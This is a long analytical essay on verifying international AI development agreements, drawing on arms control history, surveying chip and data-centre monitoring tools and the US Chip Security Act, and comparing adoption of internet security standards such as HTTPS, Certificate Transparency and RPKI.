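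In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. American scientists were recording there by that summer. The recordings helped seismologists learn how well the region's rock carried signals, and the project showed that the Soviet government would tolerate American instruments near one of its most secret places before any treaty required it to.

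The stations didn't commit either government to stop testing. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985 and resumed them in 1987. The American government wasn't a party to the arrangement. The stations needed Soviet permission, so they are an example of cooperative monitoring that came before an agreement, not of monitoring without consent. They began operating in the same summer as the Politburo's argument over inspections, so it's hard to say whether they changed Soviet views or were allowed because those views had already changed.

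### Which technologies are easy to monitor

Daley describes how Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe explain much of this record by two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Missile silos are easy to identify as military, but a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons. The second is integration, or how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and economy. An inspector who checks a widely used technology is more likely to see other secrets.

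| | Used for few other things | Used for many other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Missiles in silos, which satellites can monitor | Warships and tanks, which governments monitor by spying or by inspections at agreed places |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Nuclear fuel, which governments have let inspectors check | Biological, cyber and anti-satellite weapons, for which there are almost no verified limits |

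Governments will sometimes accept intrusive inspections, as they have for nuclear fuel. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and satellites can't show which it is making. But an inspector at a civilian nuclear plant learns little about the country's other weapons. West German officials worried in the 1960s that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also thought inspections would help convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

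A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify from a distance. Inspections could expose military secrets, because by the 1970s both the United States and the Soviet Union were using satellites for many military purposes. The two countries held talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and again in the 1980s, without success. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much. Yet in June 1979 the same two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles that each could observe from orbit.

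These two features don't account for ordinary politics. Daley points out that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons also failed because of disputes over trade secrets, defence research and export controls. He places the large computing clusters that train AI somewhere between silos and fermenters. Their size and power use make them hard to hide, but the same chips may be doing commercial, scientific and military work.

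### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better monitoring makes agreements easier depends on whether the monitor needs the other side's consent. Better unilateral monitoring usually helps, because the watcher would be spying anyway and an agreement creates little new danger. Small satellites are her clearest example. Nearly 1,000 tiny satellites were in orbit by April 2021, most of them belonging to companies and universities, and they can photograph the same place much more often than a few large ones. A government can also publish commercial pictures of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

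Unilateral monitoring can become less effective over time. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of their reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress asked whether satellites could still verify SALT II. A country that knows when a satellite passes and what it can see can more easily hide things from it.

Cooperative monitoring raises a different problem, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The watched country needs to know exactly what a monitor collects. This is hard with a human inspector, because his hosts can choose where he goes and confiscate his notes but can't control everything he sees. A fixed camera is better, but a very advanced sensor may be worse, because the watcher may refuse to explain how it works, and the watched country will then assume it collects more than it should. An old, well-understood instrument can therefore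 be easier to accept than a better new one.

Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. AI could process far more information, but governments would keep their systems secret, and neither side could be sure what an algorithm might infer from the data it received. Harack suggests that both sides read a monitoring program before it runs. That would help them check what the program collects, but not what the other side could later infer from its output.

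Daley argues that this difficulty can reinforce itself. Suppose the United States and China exchange regular reports on the use of their AI chips. Each report might be harmless, but an analyst could use a long series to work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how often its chips fail, especially by combining it with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Each government must also consider what a more powerful AI system might extract from the stored reports years later. So each shares less information, and the other becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more information and increase the fear of spying.

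Daley bases the opponents' part on the history of the test ban. Setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity weakens its signal, a trick called decoupling. This was a real possibility, but a cheat would have had to find suitable rock, dig the cavity and conceal the work. Opponents of a ban emphasized how much a cheat could hide if all went well, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be. Scientists could estimate the chance that a test would escape notice, but politicians had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

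He proposes designing monitors so that the watched country can check what they collect, keep and pass on, and having experts try to extract secrets from the monitors before anyone relies on them. He thinks this would slow the loop but not stop it.

Daley's loop is a theoretical argument, and the INF scanner shows that it can be overcome. Engineers found a way to check compliance that revealed less than an inspector would have seen. The loop also depends on the watched country being able to withhold information. A country can't stop satellites from viewing its territory, although it can hide activity under a roof. For AI, the loop is most worrying where monitoring depends on records the developer supplies, and less worrying where outsiders can observe directly.

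### What would settle the question

Measuring two things for a particular limit could settle much of the disagreement about monitoring. The first is how much cheating each government would catch from outside. A government could test this by having one team hide a forbidden activity and another look for it, using only the kinds of evidence a foreign power would have. The second is how much useful intelligence a cooperative monitor would leak for each improvement in detection. A third team could test this by trying to extract secrets from the monitor's reports.

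A government can run both tests on its own facilities without an agreement, though its rival would have more reason to believe the results if they ran the tests together. If the first test shows that monitoring from outside detects enough, the critics are wrong to say that rivals must cooperate on monitoring before they can agree to that limit. If it doesn't, and the second shows that detecting a little more would reveal many secrets, progress will require better engineering or a political change.

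Tests can't measure the prize for cheating, because it depends on what governments believe they could win. In the example, doubling the prize raises the detection rate A needs from 24 to 86 per cent. Two governments could accept the same test results but disagree about whether the monitoring was good enough if only one thought a lead in AI would be permanent.

We could learn more from history than we have so far. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but these races involve only a handful of rivalries, and Coe and Vaynman chose which negotiations to examine. The most useful comparisons are between limits that the same governments considered at the same time, such as those on warships and aircraft in the 1920s, or on nuclear tests in the air and underground in 1963. In both cases the governments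 agreed to limit what they could monitor from outside. That is good evidence that monitoring affects which limits rivals choose when they already want limits.

It is harder to tell whether better monitoring can make rival states want limits. A good test would be a negotiation in which monitoring improved a great deal while relations stayed bad and neither side's military position changed much. SALT I doesn't qualify, because the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, and the INF Treaty doesn't either, because Gorbachev had come to power.

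## Which AI verification tools one party can build or install alone

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Making, housing, powering and cooling those chips leaves evidence that a rival can look for without asking. But evidence of what the chips are computing is mostly inside the data centre, where a rival can't get it without the owner's permission.

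### Evidence that shows from outside

AI chips are easiest to follow at the factory, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. (A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI developers use.) With these five companies' help, governments could count new AI chips as they left the factory.

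Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

Large data centres are visible from space. Researchers often measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers usually found beside much larger buildings. One program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

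Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on how strict the agreement is. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If training uses a third of that speed, a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would take this long to break various limits on the size of a training run:

| Limit on one training run | Time 10,000 H100s need to reach it |
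|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3.5 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 5 weeks |
| 10²⁷ operations | 9.5 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for international agreements that name a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Two would ban training above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. Satellites could do much to enforce the loosest limits, but a site slightly too small for them to find could exceed the strictest limit in less than a week. The limits will probably have to become stricter, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

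The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis by an independent researcher, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A cheat might also link several small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training let separate sites work as one.

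### Evidence from inside the data centre

Even a perfect map of data centres wouldn't show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier must also check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and isn't doing any undeclared work. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle handle both checks alone if states developed it fully. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

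The first equipment layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip can record which program it ran and sign the record with a secret key, a process called attestation. This could give the most detailed view of what the chips did. But the owner might extract the key and forge records, or the manufacturer might have rigged the chip. Insecure chips might also need replacing. Many chips already have commercial versions of these features, including confidential computing, though Harack wouldn't rely on that against a great power.

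Network taps, the second layer, copy the data that chips send one another so an analyst can check whether it matches the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a group of chips ran the declared program and nothing else.

The third layer combines physical sensors, such as power meters, with spot checks. If the power readings show that a data centre had 100 million chip-hours available and the declared work accounts for 80 million, the owner has to explain the other 20 million. The verifier also reruns samples of the declared work on chips it trusts to see whether the results match. An owner hiding work could claim that its declared programs were inefficient and needed all 100 million hours. Baker and colleagues therefore say that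 estimating how efficiently a job could have run is an open research problem.

Scher and Thiergart describe several other tools, including one that limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training a large model across many groups requires constantly exchanging huge amounts of data, while answering customers mostly requires sending text. If each group of 128 chips had fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside, the owner could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, though inspectors would have to see the equipment and monitor it. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit.

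Another tool is a secure processor, known as a FlexHEG, that sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

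Governments may also want to check that a developer released the same model it tested for safety. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't confirm this from public documents and ordinary customer access. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip during testing and use, and checking that the code and weights are identical. A developer could set this up alone, but a rival would still have to trust the chip.

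The tools that rivals need most are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by how soon they could be used. Most of the readier ones support monitoring or administrative rules. Meters built into chips, mathematical proofs of what a training run involved, and remote off-switches were still in research and development.

### People who know

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and think all three could provide some assurance with little preparation. They don't know how well these would work, because that depends on how many people a cheating party has to involve and how loyal those people are.

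If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 such people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 has only an 18 per cent chance. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk of exposure, since a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens most of them. Staff who are loyal enough not to report a project may also be willing to lie about it in an interview, so whistleblowing and interviews could fail together.

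One government can start a reward programme without any agreement. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal exports of American chips, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant would get 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected as a result, or at least $10 million from a $100 million fine. The bill would also forbid employers to punish informants. However, an American law can't do much to protect an engineer in Beijing, and the fines that fund the rewards have to come from somebody American officials can reach.

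Intelligence agencies can look for all kinds of violations without a rival's permission, so spying depends less on cooperation than any other layer of verification. But its findings are hard for anyone else to check. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of an intercepted message may have to either reveal its source or ask other countries to take its word.

### Whose consent each tool needs

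The table groups the tools by who has to agree before anyone can install them. The last column uses the stages of adoption, from inventing a method to relying on its results.

| Who must agree | Tool | What it can show | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | Satellite pictures | Where large data centres are | Relying, for arms treaties; no AI agreement uses them yet |
| Nobody else | Spying | Whatever the sources know | Relying, in general intelligence work |
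| Nobody else | Rewards for informants | Violations that insiders know about | Ready to install; a US programme for chip smuggling awaits final approval |
| The chipmaker, or its government | Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Built in part, as software |
| The chipmaker, or its government | Security features in chips | Which program ran | Built for ordinary customers, not for rival states |
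| The chipmaker, or its government | Meters and off-switches in chips | How much a chip has computed; an off-switch stops it | Inventing |
| The inspected party | Inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are and whether they stay put | Ready to install |
| The inspected party | Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or suspicious accounts | Ready to install |
| The inspected party | Slow links between groups of chips | That large training runs are impractical | Design, using mostly existing technology |
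| Both sides, on a joint design | Network taps with a shared auditing site | What work the chips did | Design; no complete system |
| Both sides, on a joint design | Secure processors beside chips | Whether declared and actual work match | Design; perhaps two years from a tested version |
| Both sides, on a joint design | Power sensors and reruns | Whether declared work accounts for all chip time | Inventing |

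Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites, but a country can refuse to let them fly over. Electricity records could reveal a steady, heavy load, but only with the utility's cooperation. Both therefore belong with the tools that need the inspected party's consent.

Tools that need nobody's consent mostly show where computing power is, while tools that show what it is used for usually need the owner's consent. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that rivals will find it easier to agree on limits they can check from outside. For AI, this favours agreements about the number and location of large data centres over agreements about what developers do inside them, although most of the danger depends on what they do there.

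Tools that a chipmaker installs can do without the rival's consent only while the rival buys foreign chips. The US government can order Nvidia to change what it sells, but it can't put a meter in a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China.

### The dispute over locating chips

The United States bans the export of advanced AI chips to China, with some exceptions, and smugglers send them there through other countries. A chip that could prove its location would make this harder. In the usual method, servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive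 sooner than the distance allows.

The reply must also prove which chip sent it, so the chip signs it with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the key as the main danger. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore that replied in place of a chip in China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to be able to locate their exported chips. Two months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get in. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, and its head of security argued that a built-in off-switch would help hackers.

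Nvidia then released software that does part of what the lawmakers wanted. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could show which country the chips were in but wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

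The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill didn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off. Companies could count some of their existing security practices as compliance, and the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. According to Infobae, a company could choose among inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip. The signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

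The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course the company could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and he has an interest in the bill. But his account is consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which already shows which country a chip is in. In October, Nvidia said publicly that only an insignificant number of controlled chips had reached China.

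In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US authorities are investigating for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules. By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The Trump administration had given technical advice on them without endorsing them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put all three in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of early December Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half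 a century, and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign because he wanted its military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The dispute shows that a government can push a monitoring tool towards installation without its rival's agreement. The obstacles have been an industry that didn't want the rules and an administration that was slow to support them. Mistrust between the rivals has, if anything, helped the bill. But the tool serves an export ban, which the United States can impose alone. An agreement to slow AI development would also have to cover the chips that China owns legally, and China would have to accept American trackers on those chips or supply its own.

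China's worry about backdoors is also reasonable, even if Nvidia's denial is true. The Chip Security Act would only help officials find a chip, not disable it. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have licences and to check them before connecting. A country that depended on such chips could lose the use of them if Washington withdrew the licences. Chinese officials deciding whether to accept location checks now would have to consider what Congress might add later.

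### Hardware that a rival has built

If one side builds a monitoring device alone, the other has reason to distrust it. The side receiving the reports fears tampering, and the side being monitored fears that the device sends out its secrets.

Publishing the design lets both sides look for hidden functions, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed the design. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

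Cankaya therefore recommends giving up on chips that both sides trust. In his design each side uses its own computers to check the other's, and the two sides need to inspect only simple optical parts. It works as follows:

1. A tap on the line into the developer's servers turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the traffic changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the traffic.
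2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must put the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers on its own premises, some belonging to each side.
4. Each side's computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the work and look for violations. A result leaves the site only if the two sides' computers agree.

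The developer may still fear that the verifier's tap is sending out secrets. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends, so the developer can calculate the same hashes and compare them. The developer also passes the signal through its own relay, which strips out anything hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter gives the verifier a copy of the relay's output, in case the developer changed it. Both sides can check the splitters under a microscope.

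Random checks can be effective because a cheat has to escape detection every time. If the verifier examines one stretch of work in every thousand, and the forbidden work takes up 1,000 stretches, the verifier has about a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. With 5,000 stretches, the chance is over 99 per cent. But the verifier may not recognise a forbidden stretch when examining it, since the developer will have labelled it as something innocent.

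Cankaya also warns that a mismatch could come from an ordinary fault, such as a cosmic ray changing one bit in a computer's memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but excusing every fault will let cheaters blame the hardware, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

It should be possible to build the system mostly from parts already on sale. Cankaya aims to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are targets, not measurements, from a draft published in June 2026 partly so that experts would find its mistakes. The design also requires guards, cameras and regular inspections, so the parties must still let each other's people into the building, even though they don't need to trust each other's chips.

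Joint testing could show what a device reveals as well as whether it works. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't show a whole system could withstand a hostile government. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes another attempt to limit leakage, using an AI auditor like Forethought's. The auditor runs in a protected part of a computer and answers only true-or-false questions from the other side. A limit on the number of questions keeps leakage to about 80 bits per session, roughly ten letters of text. Daily sessions would leak about 3,650 letters a year, or a page or two.

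That is far too little to copy a modern AI model, but the number of bits is a poor measure of the harm. The answer to "Has the laboratory abandoned its current method?" is a single bit, yet it would be very valuable to a rival. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which questions to permit as well as how many. The auditor also depends on the kind of protected hardware that Scher and Thiergart think may not withstand an attack by a government.

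Daley suggests that the two sides make such tests persuasive to both by agreeing beforehand on what an attacker can do, disclosing who paid, letting independent groups repeat the tests and publishing the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trust could handle the most sensitive results. He thinks the work might begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones, so neither government would have to commit first. The field that would run these tests is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access.

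### When inspectors can replace technology

Most of the tools that Scher and Thiergart survey would need years of research before anyone could use them. But they think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If chips can't prove where they are, inspectors can visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. If a verifier can't tell from outside what kind of work a group of chips is doing, temporary access to the code would help. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, as a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a building and confirm that it stays off.

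This reply assumes, as Scher and Thiergart say, that important decision-makers on both sides already want an agreement enough to admit foreign inspectors. It therefore helps the critics more than it first seems to, because if rivals with enough political will can manage without the new tools, a lack of tools isn't what is holding them back. Rivals who lack the political will are going to refuse the inspectors, and may refuse the taps too.

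But the substitution also works in the other direction, which helps the supporters' case. An inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips will see how the owner cools and connects them, while a chip that reports its location may reveal only the region it is in. Each improvement in the tools reduces the access a government has to grant, and so how badly it must want the agreement. This matters most to governments that would accept some monitoring but not unrestricted access for foreign inspectors.

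Baker and colleagues observe that shared dangers have sometimes led rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly fast, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, might do the same. But political will that appears in a week may fade within a year, and a secure processor takes perhaps two years to design and test. After such a crisis, governments would have to rely on whatever already existed, probably inspectors, cameras and interviews, and support might run out sooner if these were more intrusive. This seems to be the best argument for building the tools before anyone has agreed to use them.

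### Trials that one side could run

One government could install Cankaya's taps in a working data centre on its own territory and test whether they miss cheating or leak secrets, as it could with any other monitor. The trial would also show whether the system costs closer to 1 per cent or 30 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. If a skilled team could cheat for months without being caught, the tools for checking what developers do would be further away than their supporters hope.

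Testing whether a rival's hardware can be trusted requires a second country but not a treaty. American and Chinese laboratories could each build some taps, plant faults in a few, and exchange the taps. If each laboratory found nearly all the planted faults, mutual inspection could replace much of the need for trust. If the faults went undetected, designers would have to rely on each side bringing its own computers, with the guards and access that requires.

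If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will test chip location checks without anyone having to arrange a trial. The commerce secretary would have a year to write the reporting rules, and smugglers would then have a strong financial reason to defeat whatever checks the companies chose. A tool that smugglers can fool within months has little chance against a government. A tool that resisted smugglers for several years might still fail against a government, but Beijing and Washington would have some evidence to discuss beyond each other's promises.

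## Whether early adopters gain when few others have joined

Internet engineers have spent three decades trying to get websites and networks around the world to install better security tools, though nobody has had the authority to require all of them to do so. Some tools spread across most of the web within a few years, while others have hardly spread at all. This history is evidence about the middle position, which depends on the first adopters either gaining something at once or needing only a small push.

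### Encrypted websites

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or change it. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust.

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. Administrators often needed over an hour to install one, and had to do it again every year or so. Between 55 and 70 per cent of page loads were still unencrypted. That December a new non-profit authority, Let's Encrypt, began giving certificates away, with software that installed and renewed them automatically. Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights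 group, paid to get it started. It cost about $3 million to run in 2018, or about two cents for each of the 155 million domain names its valid certificates covered by January 2019.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020, and has barely changed since. Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Let's Encrypt's own estimate of worldwide encryption, quoted in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, is lower than Chrome's, at around 80 per cent.

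A shopkeeper who installed an HTTPS certificate on her online shop in 2015 protected her customers immediately, even if no other shop had one, because browsers had supported HTTPS for about twenty years. The spread of HTTPS is therefore good evidence that people will adopt a useful tool once it costs them almost nothing, but weak evidence about tools that are useful only when others have them.

Let's Encrypt faced a problem of the second kind, because its certificates would be worthless until browsers trusted them. Getting every browser to approve a new authority and waiting for the approval to reach old phones would have taken years. Let's Encrypt considered buying an approved authority's master key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Then in October 2014 it persuaded IdenTrust, an authority that major browsers already trusted, to vouch for its certificates. That one contract made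 them valid in nearly every browser from the first day.

It is harder to say how much of the rise Let's Encrypt caused. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the web-hosting market in its first year, as its founders had hoped. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 popular sites and found that the share without encryption fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in January 2019. But three quarters of the consistently popular sites using Let's Encrypt by then had previously had a certificate from another authority. Let's Encrypt also secured under 4 per cent of the connections made by people testing Firefox. It probably contributed mainly by bringing in small sites, while larger ones mostly paid for their own encryption.

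Websites also faced growing pressure to encrypt. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and Chrome began marking all unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2018. Adoption also took far fewer decisions than there were websites, because one hosting company could add encryption for many sites. About 200 hosting companies built in Let's Encrypt, and one group of hosting brands accounted for nearly 34 million sites.

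Compulsion came last, once the subsidy and earlier pressure had made it practical by leaving few sites without HTTPS. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS, as Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reported. Nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. If Google had introduced the rule in 2015, it would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have turned it off or changed browsers.

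### A tool that needed both ends

DANE, an alternative published in 2012, lets a site's owner put details of its certificate in the domain name system, which browsers use to look up site addresses. A browser could then check the certificate without relying on a certificate authority. Aas and colleagues reported in 2019 that essentially no web servers used DANE and that no major browser supported it. Neither websites nor browsers gained anything by adopting it before the other did. Until every browser supported DANE, a website would still need an ordinary certificate for visitors whose browsers did not.

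They suggest that future schemes could get round this by attaching the new kind of proof to an ordinary certificate. Old browsers would still accept the certificate, while newer ones could also check the proof. The first website to do this would lose very little. An AI developer could likewise build a monitor that produced both the audit its customers already ask for and evidence a rival might later want.

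### Certificate Transparency

A certificate authority can issue a certificate for somebody else's website by mistake or after being hacked. After several such cases, including one involving Google's own domain, Google developed Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit certificates to public logs designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

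A certificate authority gains very little if it is the only one logging its certificates. It exposes its own mistakes but not its competitors', and an attacker can simply use an authority that doesn't log. Browsers solved this problem by requiring logging. Chrome required proof of logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019). An authority that refused could no longer sell new certificates that Chrome would accept.

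*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) found that about 33 per cent of connections in a university's traffic carried a log's promise to record the certificate, with no jump after Chrome's deadline. Chrome's rule applied only to new certificates, and older ones could remain valid for two years or more. By 2024, Chrome and Safari, which together had over 90 per cent of the browser market, accepted only certificates that appeared in several logs, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024). Google didn't need every browser maker's agreement to begin. Firefox, which has far fewer users, started enforcing a similar rule only in 2025.

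*We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor TechnologyChecker, gives Cloudflare's count of 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026. The post attributes 54 per cent of them to Let's Encrypt, or about 66 million a day. Let's Encrypt issues only about ten million on its busiest days, so the count must include many copies.

Someone still has to check that the logs keep their promises. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), some Chrome users send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to a monitor that Google runs. If each user reports a certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker shows a fake one to *n* users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, an attack on 3,000 users has a 95 per cent chance of detection, but an attack on a single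 dissident has only 0.1 per cent. The check also depends on trusting Google. Chrome users already do, since they run its browser, but two rival governments have no company that they both trust in this way.

### Routing security and IPv6

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. By default, networks accept these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced a route to YouTube's addresses. The route spread around the world, and the site was unreachable for about two hours.

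RPKI reduces this danger. The regional bodies that hand out internet addresses began offering it in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce the block, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match the record.

Publishing a record helps a network only if others check announcements against it, and checking helps only if others have published records. If networks carrying a tenth of traffic check, a newly published record protects its owner from false announcements on about a tenth of routes. But publishing takes little effort, because the regional bodies host the records, and a few large carriers can quickly raise the share of checked traffic. AT&T, NTT and Telia were among the carriers that began rejecting false announcements around 2019 and 2020. This also protected smaller networks that did no checking, because the bad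 routes no longer reached them.

In May 2024, thirteen years after the service began, published records first covered half of the routes in the older and larger part of the internet's address system. Adoption had been almost entirely voluntary. That June, the US communications regulator proposed requiring the largest American broadband providers to report on their plans for routing security.

RPKI shows who may announce an address, but an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network. BGPsec, a successor to the Secure-BGP design, prevents this by having each network along a path sign it. Engineers agreed on the standard in 2017, and practically nobody uses it. If one network along the path doesn't take part, the chain of signatures breaks, so a lone adopter does extra computing and gets no protection. Robert Lychev, Sharon Goldberg and Michael Schapira calculated in 2013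 that even fairly wide use of such a system would add little to what RPKI provides, unless networks gave security priority over cheaper routes.

Some engineers have since turned to a design called ASPA, in which a network publishes a signed list of the companies that carry its traffic. Others can use the list to spot many impossible paths, even if the networks in between haven't adopted ASPA. It offers weaker guarantees than BGPsec would in full use, but stronger ones when few networks have joined.

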